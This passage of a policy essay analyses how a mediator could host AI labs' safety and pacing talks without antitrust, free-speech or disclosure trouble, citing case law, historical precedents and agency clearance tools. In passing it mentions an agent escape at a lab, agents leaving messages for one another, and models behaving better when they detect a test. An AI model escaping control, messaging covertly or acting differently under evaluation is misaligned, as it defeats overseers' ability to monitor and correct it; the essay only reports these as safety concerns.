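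The same sequence could happen during mediated talks if North found a fault in South's model and told the mediator, as the labs had agreed to do. If the mediator answered to the Commerce Secretary, South could lose its product that evening, and North might gain South's customers. The labs would soon stop reporting each other's faults, or start reporting them to win customers. Amazon's motives in June are unknown, but it sells its own models as well as investing in Anthropic.

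Three days after Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic's Tom Brown discussed AI safety with two senior officials, Michael and Lutnick, according to The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety*.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Authority | Technical skill | Confidentiality | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Can summon chief executives and direct agencies | Little of its own | Weak | High: it ordered agencies to drop Anthropic |
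| CAISI | Can invite and test, but not compel | Good, with few staff | Fairly good, if its department respects it | Considerable: it belongs to Commerce |
| Antitrust agencies | Can clear an agreement or sue over it | Strong on competition, weaker on AI | Good against outsiders | High: they may prosecute what they hear |
| Security agency | Can classify information and assess threats | Strong on cybersecurity | Very good against outsiders | High if it uses the models or belongs to the Pentagon |
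| Independent chair | Only what the appointment gives | Depends on the person and staff | Depends on the terms | Lowest, if the chair is secure in the job |

The White House is the only candidate that can make the rest of the government keep a promise. It could instruct the Pentagon and the Commerce Department to ignore anything a company discloses in the talks when they award contracts or issue licences. But a president who has called fear of AI a hoax would be an odd choice to chair talks about pacing, and White House staff would struggle to keep politics out of them.

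CAISI has the most relevant experience. Its department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI this spring, and a body that tests models can tell when a lab exaggerates its safeguards. But it is small. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that CAISI has $15 million a year and needs $84 million for the work the president's AI plan assigns it. Amazon took its complaint to the Treasury Secretary, which suggests that companies do not think CAISI makes the decisions. CAISI's staff also could not have promised Anthropic in June that the Secretary of their own department would not interfere with its models.

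The antitrust agencies are poorly suited to chair meetings between the labs. A lab that described a proposed pause to a Justice Department lawyer might be describing a per se offence. The department's leniency policy, which spares the first cartel member to confess, would also give each lab reason to wonder what the others were telling the department in private. These agencies are more useful for reviewing a finished draft.

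Among the security agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA) knows the most about AI-enabled hacking, but it belongs to the Pentagon and reportedly uses Mythos. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect civilian networks, has less of a conflict of interest but lacks money and influence. The June order gave both agencies a part in designing classified tests for frontier models. Classification keeps secrets from foreign governments, but many of the labs' own researchers have no security clearance and couldn't see them either.

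An independent chair has less power but also fewer enemies. The European Union used independent chairs to draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The companies might well prefer this approach. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that Altman told his staff an industry standards body should not depend on the US government to lead it. But the government would still appoint the chair, and a chair whom the president can dismiss over a disagreement is hardly independent.

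The terms of appointment therefore matter as much as the person. A good arrangement would give the chair a fixed term, public funding and no financial interest in any AI company. CAISI could lend technical staff who reported only to the chair during the talks. The Pentagon and the Commerce Department would promise in writing not to seek or use what the companies disclosed. That promise is needed because existing confidentiality rules generally don't stop one agency from passing information to another. They make it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, and they let agencies withhold confidential business information from public requests. If an agency broke the promise, the chair could only resign and explain why. Private plaintiffs could also subpoena the chair's notes, so the chair should put few commercial details in writing.

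### When persuasion becomes unlawful pressure

Officials are allowed to try to persuade companies, which mediation requires. Three Supreme Court cases mark the limit of that persuasion when speech is involved.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for the young. The commission could not ban anything, but its letters mentioned its power to recommend prosecutions, and police officers visited a distributor to ask what he had done about the lists. He stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats". It did not rule out private consultations in which officials genuinely meant to help a distributor obey the law.

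In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, a New York insurance regulator, had told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would overlook other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. It considered the official's words and tone, her regulatory power, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences. An appeals court later held Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

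In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five individuals sued federal officials for pressing social media companies to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Supreme Court did not decide whether this was coercion, because it found that the plaintiffs lacked standing. They had not shown that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause them harm. A researcher who objected that a lab had withheld a model at an official's request would face the same difficulty, since every large lab has safety policies that might explain the decision. The lab could prove standing more easily, but it may not want to sue a government that is both its customer and its regulator.

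All three cases concern speech, which limits their use here. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* clearly cover an official who threatens a lab to stop it from publishing a safety paper or criticising the government. Slowing a training run looks more like ordinary business conduct, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether releasing a model is speech. A threat to cancel a contract unless a lab trains more slowly might therefore not violate the First Amendment, though it could exceed the official's powers under statute. To make that statutory argument in court, the lab usually needs a formal decision to challenge, and a threat made by telephone is not a formal decision.

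Lin's ruling extends the protection a little. She cited *Vullo* in rejecting the argument that a contract dispute involves no speech. She also distinguished the government's freedom to choose its suppliers from its attempt to stop other businesses from dealing with Anthropic. Under her reasoning, officials may decline to buy from a lab that rejects their terms, but they may not try to ruin it because it explained its refusal in public. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

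### Signs of a coerced agreement

An observer can learn most from what happens to a company that refuses. In June, Anthropic refused a voluntary request and promptly received an order backed by criminal penalties. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted organisations, and OpenAI agreed, although it had not planned to do so. Nobody has reported a threat, but Anthropic's example made one largely unnecessary. Altman called the process "very productive" on television, but he wrote in a leaked memo that the limited release departed from the company's preferred method. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the eventual wide release.

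Other signs are easier to check in advance:

- **The person asking.** A request from a chair with no power over licences or contracts is easier to refuse than one from a Cabinet secretary.
- **The deadline.** Weeks allow a company to test a claim and consult its lawyers, which it cannot do in 90 minutes.
- **The consequence of refusal.** A new testing rule is a natural response to a dangerous model. Losing unrelated government contracts looks like punishment.
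- **The treatment of rivals.** Officials who apply the same terms to every lab are less likely to be settling a score.
- **The written record.** A voluntary request should state its reasons and say that refusal carries no penalty, and the company should be free to publish it.

None of these is conclusive alone. An emergency can justify a short deadline, and a company may call a process coercive because it dislikes the result.

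### Why some threat may be necessary

Companies seldom accept costly limits unless they expect refusing to be worse. In the spring, sources at the leading labs told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps" (*New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*). The prisoner's dilemma described earlier shows why such a threat works. Suppose a company that races has a probability *q* of facing a new law that lowers its payoff by 10 points. Racing against a pacing rival is then worth 8 − 10*q*, against 6 for pacing, so pacing is better once *q* exceeds 20%. Above 30%, pacing is better whatever the rival does, so neither company has to trust the other.

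The threat of regulation has to fall on the companies that refuse to agree. If Congress would regulate every lab equally when talks failed, each lab would have a reason to let the others make the concessions needed to prevent regulation. A statute could avoid this by giving credit to any lab that kept an approved agreement.

A threat is also more likely to get companies to sign an agreement than to make them comply with it. In 1998 European carmakers, facing possible legislation, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target, and the European Union legislated in 2009.

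This argument justifies legislators in openly threatening a general law that would apply to every company on the same terms, but it does not justify threatening one company's contracts or export licences. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill in June that would require the largest developers to have independent audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Members of Congress can tell the companies that they will pass something like it if the talks fail. The mediator should be someone who can neither pass the bill nor stop it, so that a company can admit a weakness during the talks without giving evidence to the people who will decide its penalty.

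## Running the meetings

Convening the meetings has legal consequences. Plaintiffs in any later lawsuit will ask who met, what they told each other and what each company did next. A careful chair can make honest safety talks much easier to defend.

### An official in the room gives no immunity

A meeting called by the government can still be illegal, though executives may assume otherwise. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), a jury convicted oil companies that had better reasons for that assumption than AI labs have now.

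In the early 1930s, small refiners in Texas and neighbouring states produced more petrol than they could store. They sold the surplus for whatever they could get, which pulled down prices across the Midwest. The National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 let industries write codes of conduct and exempted actions under an approved code from antitrust law. Harold Ickes, the Interior Secretary, administered the oil code. In July 1934 he asked Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, to lead an industry effort to restore depressed markets. Early the next year the large companies began buying the surplus, each from one or more small refiners known as its "dancing partners".

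The companies argued that federal officials had acquiesced. The Supreme Court did not need to decide how much the officials knew, because the companies had not followed the Act's procedure for approval. The Court reasoned that if officials could immunise a scheme they had merely "winked at", volunteers would be making national policy instead of Congress. Even a proper approval would not have covered all of the buying, which continued after the Act lapsed in June 1935.

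AI labs today have no statute to rely on, not even an expired one. If a Cabinet secretary attended their meeting and praised a sixty-day pause, they could still be prosecuted or sued. A lab might have a defence to prosecution if the Justice Department had told it that the pause was lawful. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the Supreme Court let a company accused of polluting a river argue that the government's regulations had misled it. But that defence would probably not stop subscribers from claiming damages, and a chair from outside the department could not give it to the labs. Congress can give companies a defence for taking part in meetings that officials chair, as it did in the Defense Production Act, but an invitation alone does not. The chair should tell the labs this at the first meeting and record it in the minutes.

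### Invitations, agenda and lawyers

If an independent chair invites only the four labs from the earlier example, they can agree more easily than a larger group could, but the companies left out may suspect that their rivals are writing rules against them. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that the safety talks OpenAI disclosed in September included only Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and SpaceXAI also build frontier models.

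The chair can reduce the suspicion by publishing a criterion for invitations, such as having trained a model with more than a stated amount of computing power. Smaller developers could attend the sessions on attacks and faults, where a larger group is useful, and comment on drafts of anything else. Only the labs that a checkpoint would bind need to negotiate it. Chip makers could advise on how to measure computing power, but they profit when labs train more, so they should not help set the limits.

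The chair then circulates a written agenda about a week ahead, and each company's lawyers approve it. Each item should name a safety problem and the document the meeting should produce. "How to detect agents that leave messages for one another" is a good item, but "Plans for next-generation models" is not, because discussing it could lead the labs to reveal their timetables. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* recommends defining the collaboration narrowly for the same reason. If someone raises a new subject during the meeting, the chair should postpone it until the lawyers have reviewed it.

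Each lab needs its own antitrust lawyer in the room, and the chair needs another who can stop a discussion. In April, before the current request, the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief said that information-sharing between AI companies was "certainly something that we monitor", according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. But the lawyers' presence does not make the conversation privileged, and a court will usually let plaintiffs ask what competitors said to each other.

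If the talk turns to release dates, South's lawyer should object aloud and leave with South's staff if it continues, and the minutes should record both. Leaving quietly may not be enough. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court said that a company can show it withdrew from a conspiracy by acting against the conspiracy's purpose and communicating this in a way likely to reach the others.

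### What each lab may disclose

The chair needs to know things that the labs can't safely tell each other. Staff can consult a rule like the one below before they speak.

| Subject | In the joint session | To the chair alone |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or an escaped agent | How it happened, how to recognise it, how to stop it | The customers affected and any delay to products |
| A failed safety test | The type of weakness, if other labs should look for it | The unreleased model and its score |
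| A proposed checkpoint | The test and the pass mark | When the lab expects a model to reach it |
| A proposed delay | Nothing before legal clearance | After clearance, the longest delay the lab could accept |
| Prices and customer contracts | Nothing | Nothing |

Announcing only an average still reveals too much when the group is this small. Suppose the talks have legal clearance and four labs privately tell the chair that they could accept delays of 30, 60, 90 and 120 days. If the chair announces the average of 75, North, which said 30, can work out that the other three average 90. With only two labs, each could calculate the other's answer. US antitrust agencies once offered health-care providers a safe harbour for exchanging statistics, but it required data from at least five providers, with none supplying more than a quarter of the total. Four labs would have been too few to qualify,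 and the agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023.

The chair can learn more by putting one proposal to each lab separately. If the chair asks about 45 days and North refuses, the chair tells everyone only that the proposal failed, and the other three learn that somebody refused but not who. If all four accept, the chair announces it. The chair cannot repeat the question many times, because if 45 days fails and 30 is then accepted, everyone learns roughly where one lab's limit lies.

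### Separate meetings can still produce an agreement

By meeting privately with each lab, a mediator can correct the labs' mistaken beliefs about each other, which are the obstacle to pacing in the assurance game described earlier. Private meetings do not avoid antitrust law, because competitors can form an illegal agreement through an intermediary without ever meeting each other. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy.

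In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain had sent the same letter to eight film distributors, with all eight names at the top. He asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed their films after the first run. The Supreme Court upheld the finding of a conspiracy without proof that the distributors had discussed the letter among themselves, because each had gone along with the plan knowing that the others had received the same invitation. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's case against Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs and had carried assurances between them that their rivals would do the same.

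A mediator who tells South that North will pause if South does is carrying the same kind of assurance. The mediator's good motives may matter under the rule of reason, but the two competitors have still exchanged promises. This causes little trouble for warnings and joint tests, since the labs may lawfully agree on them. But the labs should have legal protection before the chair asks any of them to commit to a pause or a shared cap on computing power. Until then, the chair can ask each lab what evidence of danger would lead it to slow down alone, and keep the answers private.

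### Minutes and final decisions

Minutes should record who attended, which papers circulated, when a lawyer interrupted and what the meeting decided. Like the chair's notes, they should leave out commercial details. It is sensible to keep the minutes sparse, but participants should not delete their messages. The four defendants in the subscribers' lawsuit already have a duty to preserve records that bear on it. A lab that set its meeting chats to disappear would risk court sanctions and would look guilty.

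After the talks, each lab decides for itself whether to adopt the draft. It should write down its own safety and business reasons before it hears what the others have decided. If one lab adopts a testing standard because its engineers think the tests work, a record of that reason will make it harder for a court to infer a conspiracy when another lab adopts the same standard a week later. Keeping such records is also good corporate practice, since Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* lists directors' fiduciary duties among the risks that companies must manage.

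Conditional promises need particular care. In an essay on recursive self-improvement, quoted in Lawfare, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". In a published essay, this is a statement of policy. If an Anthropic executive repeated it in a meeting and a rival answered "so would we", the two companies would be close to an agreement, and separate board votes afterwards would not undo it.

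### Hanley and Rao's case for structure without an exemption

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. It proposes instead to structure the safety talks until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Its position is well supported for warnings, testing and voluntary standards. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said that legitimate safety collaboration needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it (quoted in Mondaq). OpenAI takes the same view of its current talks.

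Well-structured meetings could also solve a problem that the exemption's critics tend to overlook. Felstead points out that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter collaboration even when it is demonstrably beneficial. A company's lawyer has less reason to keep engineers from attending if the meeting has an agenda, a disclosure rule and a chair who can stop the discussion. But Mondaq warns that aggressive private litigants may still sue over legitimate safety measures, and no meeting procedure can prevent that.

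Careful procedure helps much less with a joint slowdown, because a pause needs mutual commitments, and those prove an agreement however the chair runs the meetings. Talks without an exemption could produce the tests and measurements that a pause would need, but the labs would still lack legal protection for the pause itself. Calling the request for an exemption a ruse is fair if the companies only want to talk, but less fair if they mean to slow down together, because a joint slowdown carries real legal risk whatever their motives.

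The proposal also depends on how long the wait for better leadership lasts. That leadership might arrive with the new Congress in January 2027 or a new president in January 2029. Amodei fears a serious accident within six to twelve months of his September essay, so a stopgap that lasts until 2029 would have to provide most of the protection itself. It would also need a host that the labs trust and that does not depend on the White House.

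### When the public can attend or see the papers

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 can require meetings to be open to the public. It applies when the president or an agency sets up a group to obtain advice, or controls an existing group closely enough to count as "utilizing" it, and some members are not federal employees. The government must then give the committee a charter and a balanced membership, announce its meetings, normally at least 15 days ahead, and let the public attend. A federal officer approves the agenda and attends the whole meeting. An agency head can close all or part of a meeting to protect trade secrets or classified information, but must give written reasons.

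The purpose of the meeting therefore matters more than who attends. The Act probably applies if a federal chair asks the four labs to recommend a safety test for the government to adopt, but probably not if the labs negotiate a warning system with each other while the chair keeps order, because then they are not advising the government. In *Association of American Physicians and Surgeons v. Clinton* (1993), a federal appeals court looked for an organised structure, a fixed membership and a specific purpose, and contrasted such a group with individuals who each give their own view. A series of one-to-one consultations is usually outside the Act.

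A convener can keep the labs' bargaining separate from any collective advice to the government. The labs would bargain in private, while a chartered committee that included academics and smaller developers would give the advice in public. If the convener mixed the two, a court could order the release of the committee's papers, including some that the labs had expected to stay private.

The Freedom of Information Act covers documents rather than meetings. Anyone can request an agency's records, but the agency can withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The chair should therefore give that assurance in writing and have each lab mark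 what it hands over as confidential. Agencies normally notify a company before releasing its information, so the company has time to object.

This protection has gaps. An agency can withhold its own internal deliberations, but the Supreme Court held in 2001 that this exemption does not cover papers from outsiders pursuing their own interests. A lab's negotiating position may therefore need to qualify as commercial information to be withheld. The Act does not cover the president's immediate staff, so talks run from the White House can remain secret for years. Freedom-of-information exemptions do not bind a court that orders disclosure in a lawsuit or a congressional committee with a subpoena.

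### The New York Fed's meeting of September 1998

Congress exempted the Federal Reserve from the advisory committee law, and one of the best-known private meetings of companies took place at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund in Connecticut, had borrowed heavily to bet on small differences between bond prices. By September 1998 it had lost most of its capital. Its lenders and trading partners faced a problem much like the labs'. Each would do best by selling its positions first, but if they all sold at once, they would all lose heavily.

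Peter Fisher, a senior official at the New York Fed, visited the fund on 20 September and saw how large its positions were. On 22 September he brought together Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, which began working on a plan with the Swiss bank UBS. More firms joined them at the Fed that evening. The next day the talks stopped while Goldman, the insurer AIG and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway made a rival offer for the fund. The offer expired within about an hour, after the fund's head, John Meriwether, said he could not accept it on those terms. The firms then resumed their talks.

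Fourteen firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. Eleven contributed $300 million each, Société Générale $125 million, and Lehman Brothers and Paribas $100 million each. Bear Stearns, which cleared the fund's trades, refused. The Fed provided the room and stressed the urgency, but it put in no money. Its officials told Congress the following week that they had not pressured any firm to take part. The new owners wound the fund down in an orderly way and had their money back by early 2000.

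Bear Stearns' refusal suggests that the invitation was voluntary, but the Fed did not supervise Bear Stearns, and a bank that it did supervise may have felt less free to refuse. The economist Kevin Dowd argued in 1999 that the Fed's involvement had undermined a private solution, because the fund's managers could turn down Berkshire's offer when they expected a better one from the meeting. An AI mediator should ask whether the labs would act alone if nobody offered them a joint plan.

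The bankers' agreement was easier to make than one between labs would be. The bankers could check within days that each firm had paid, and a firm that had paid could not secretly take the money back. They were also investing in a fund together, without promising to restrict their own businesses. A lab that promised to pace its development would have to keep that promise every day for months, while the temptation to cheat grew.

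### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, President Biden met the leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House and announced eight voluntary commitments. The companies promised, among other things, to have their models tested before release, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to share information about risks. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The government brought the companies together and publicised the result, but promised little itself.

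Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an early result of the information-sharing promise. But the commitments had no common timetable or auditor, and the companies did not agree on what would count as keeping them.

Two years later, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), using public evidence and a detailed checklist based on the eight promises. The average company scored just over half, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These figures measure disclosure as well as conduct, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero. But a rival deciding whether to trust that company would have no more information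 than the researchers did. A convener can avoid some of this uncertainty by having the companies agree, before the meeting ends, on what each will publish and when.

### The White House process of 2026

The executive order of 2 June, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*), followed months of infighting among the Commerce Department, national security officials and pro-industry aides. They had disagreed over a tougher version, and Trump had called off its signing, according to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). The final order gave four agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Officials could then label a model a "covered frontier model" and negotiate early access to it, which companies could refuse without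 penalty.

By early July the administration was negotiating release standards with the companies. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report from 27 July that the White House had sent the companies a draft and they were commenting on it. Also in July, CAISI's director left after three months in the job, and the centre had only an acting head.

On 4 August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and those present agreed to the framework. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined which capabilities or risks qualify. The framework appears to leave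 out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some developers of these models worry that customers will now prefer "government-approved" closed models.

The secrecy has left even basic terms uncertain. Nolan reports that developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release, while SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) says the period is at least 30 days. A smaller lab planning a release needs to know which is right. The government has good reason to classify a test that hackers could study, but much less reason to hide how long the review lasts.

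The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each developer is to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee make sure that problems are fixed. The text sets no common limit on capabilities or pace. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) adds that the accord sets no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors.

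The mild terms probably explain why so many signed. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had promised to. An early version of the Associated Press story reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI, and both could sign without conceding anything to Amodei. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting, but neither company signed.

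The government was a party to the August framework, because it wanted early access to the companies' models for itself and negotiated the terms with companies that were free to refuse. Its role in the September accord is less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* quotes Trump as saying "I signed it as president", so the government is formally a party. But all four steps are for the companies to carry out, and the government has taken on no comparable obligation. Officials did not use either agreement to mediate a bargain in which one lab slowed down because another had promised to.

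The companies' regular meetings under the accord could have a convener. Trump called the document "morally binding" and, according to Rugaber and colleagues, suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort and said he would name an overseer after consulting the industry. If he sets up the committee to advise him and appoints people from outside the government, the advisory committee law will probably require it to hold open meetings. The companies' own meetings remain subject to antitrust law. Before the first one, the overseer should publish an agenda and a rule for who is invited, and appoint an antitrust lawyer with the authority to stop the discussion.

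## Getting clearance from the antitrust agencies

A government can reduce the legal risk of some of these agreements without a new law. The Justice Department (DOJ) can issue a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed plan, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can give an advisory opinion. The two agencies can also publish a policy statement that covers a whole class of conduct. Companies can register a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Registration limits what they would pay if they lost a lawsuit, and it is the only one of these four tools that binds a court.

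| Tool | Who applies | What they disclose | How long it takes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Every company that wants cover | The whole plan, its documents and any oral understandings | Three to six months in the past | Nobody: it states DOJ's present intention |
| FTC advisory opinion | Any person or company | All the relevant facts | No deadline | The FTC, until it rescinds the opinion, and only if the commissioners gave it |
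| Policy statement | Nobody | Nothing | As long as the agencies like | Nobody, though courts may find it persuasive |
| Registration of a joint venture | Any member, for the whole venture | Members' names, and the venture's nature and objectives | Members file within 90 days of signing | Federal and state courts |

### Business review letters

DOJ has only just revived its business review letters. Its Antitrust Division issued more than 150 of them between 1991 and 2021, then stopped when President Biden took office, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice* (2026). On 8 July 2026 Dina Kallay, a deputy head of the division, gave companies an "open invitation" to apply again.

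Suppose North, South, East and West want a letter for agreement B, the joint safety tests. All four must sign the request, because under DOJ's *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010) a letter applies only to the companies that requested it. They must also submit the draft agreement, all relevant data and a written account of any oral understandings. The division considers only proposed conduct, so it could clear the next round of talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not the rounds they have already held. It gives no oral clearance, so even if an official is encouraging, the companies have no clearance until the head of the division or a delegate signs a letter.

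The division offers companies a faster review of joint ventures and information exchanges if they send many documents at the start. According to DOJ's *What Is A Business Review*, it asks members of a venture for two years of business plans covering any product the venture will offer, and participants in an exchange for a sample of everything they will share. Both must supply documents that discuss whether the plan is legal. The labs should settle beforehand whether this includes their lawyers' advice, because most courts hold that a company that shows privileged documents to the government can no longer withhold them from private plaintiffs. Each lab should also send its business plans separately so that its rivals don't see them in the joint application.

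In return, the division tries to answer within 60 to 90 days, though it calls this a target, not a deadline. Morrison Foerster says the wait has usually been three to six months and thinks it may well be longer now because the division is short of staff. A six-month wait starting in early December would end in June 2027, and the period in which Amodei fears a serious accident begins in March. The agencies can move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer pandemic-related requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and DOJ issued nine letters that year. A mediator could ask for a similar promise before the labs apply.

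The division publishes the request along with its answer, and within 30 days it opens the supporting papers to the public for a year. A lab can ask it to withhold some of them, for instance by showing that disclosure would hurt the lab's competitive position. But the division may keep everything it receives and use it "for all governmental purposes", even if the labs withdraw their request. The confidentiality promises a mediator obtains from the Pentagon and the Commerce Department should therefore cover these papers too.

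DOJ explains elsewhere that applicants generally get one of three answers: it does not presently intend to sue, it declines to say, or it will sue. If it declines to say, the labs are no safer from a lawsuit than before, and their plan is public. A request about agreement E would probably lead DOJ to threaten a suit, and the subscribers' lawyers could show that threat to the judge. The labs would do better to ask about agreements A and B first, and about D only in a form that lets the other labs keep competing when one of them fails a test.

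### Advisory opinions from the FTC

Any person or company can ask the FTC for advice on something it proposes to do. Under the FTC's *General Procedures*, the commissioners answer a request themselves, where practicable, if the question is novel and has no clear precedent or the subject is of significant public interest. A capability checkpoint meets both conditions. FTC staff can answer other requests.

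Unlike a DOJ letter, an opinion from the FTC's commissioners comes with a promise not to proceed against a company that disclosed all the facts, relied on the opinion in good faith and stopped promptly when told to. The commissioners can still rescind the opinion. An opinion from FTC staff includes no such promise, and neither kind binds DOJ. The FTC also normally declines requests that would need extensive investigation, and a request about a checkpoint based on disputed safety tests might need one. The two agencies decide between themselves which will handle a request, so the labs probably cannot get an answer from both.

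This procedure is separate from a guidance programme that the FTC opened in September 2026. The FTC's consumer protection staff run that programme, which deals with ambiguities and conflicts in the agency's own rules, according to Mondaq's *FTC Bureau Of Consumer Protection Launches New Program*.

### The guidelines withdrawn in 2024

For 24 years companies could often do without either procedure, because the agencies had published guidelines in 2000 on how they judged collaborations between competitors. According to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*, the guidelines included a safety zone, under which the agencies would not challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of each affected market. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew the guidelines, saying they were no longer reliable, and advised companies to read the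 statutes and cases instead. The FTC voted three to two for the withdrawal, and Andrew Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented.

Ferguson now chairs the FTC and wants to replace the withdrawn guidelines. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comment on new guidance, and DOJ's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* quotes his complaint that the withdrawal had left "millions of businesses in the dark". Amato's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) noted that the agencies had not said whether or when they would issue any. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the revision as still in progress, and by early December the agencies had announced no new guidelines.

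New guidelines might help the labs less than they hope. *The “Safety” Cartel*, in the newsletter aicentral, reports that one submission to the inquiry proposed a safety zone for joint research with a market-share limit of 25%, but four leading labs would together hold far more than that of the market for frontier models. The old safety zones also excluded agreements that are illegal per se, and new ones almost certainly would too, so they wouldn't protect a pause.

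### The 2014 statement on cyber threats

DOJ and FTC's April 2014 *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* is still in use. The agencies issued it to reassure companies whose lawyers had warned them against exchanging information about hacking. It covers incident reports, alerts, and technical details such as the internet address an attack came from or the data pattern that identifies a piece of malicious software. The agencies wrote that they would apply the rule of reason and consider why the companies shared the information, what kind of information it was, and whether sharing it was likely to harm competition. They concluded that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise concerns. Such information helps a company recognise and block an attack without revealing its rival's prices or plans.

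The agencies relied on a letter that DOJ sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit. The institute wanted energy companies to exchange best practices and reports of weaknesses, and later perhaps details of live attacks. DOJ had no objection as long as the companies discussed only security and followed the institute's proposed ban on discussing prices, purchasing and future product innovation. AI labs would find it difficult to avoid discussing future products, because some of their most worrying incidents, such as the July escape at OpenAI, involve models they have not released.

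DOJ first applied the 2014 statement that October, to a platform called TruSTAR. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Issues First Business Review Letter Following Agencies’ Joint Policy Statements* (2014), members submitted anonymous reports of attacks, with technical details and remedies, and could question the anonymous author in a private forum. To take part, they had to certify that they would not exchange competitively sensitive information. DOJ considered the reports too technical to help members coordinate prices. The four labs could copy nearly all of this for agreement A, but with only four members, they could often guess whose model had misbehaved.

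The statement does not cover everything the labs would want to share under agreement A. It concerns threats to computer systems, which the Obama administration had defined as actions that may lead to unauthorised access to a system, or to its manipulation or impairment. The July attack on Hugging Face fits that definition, but a discovery that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen does not, nor does evidence that a model behaves better when it detects a test. The labs have at least as much reason to share these findings, and the agencies could explicitly include them in an updated statement.

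The statement covers only what companies tell each other, so it does not cover the promises to hold products back in Agreements D and E. In it, the agencies treat a loss of output or innovation as a harm to look for, and they warn that antitrust issues could arise if companies use information sharing as a cover for limiting competition. An update that only added AI to the list of threats would not change this. Labs also have another reason to want a new version of the statement, because the agencies took much of their reasoning in 2014 from the guidelines they have since withdrawn.

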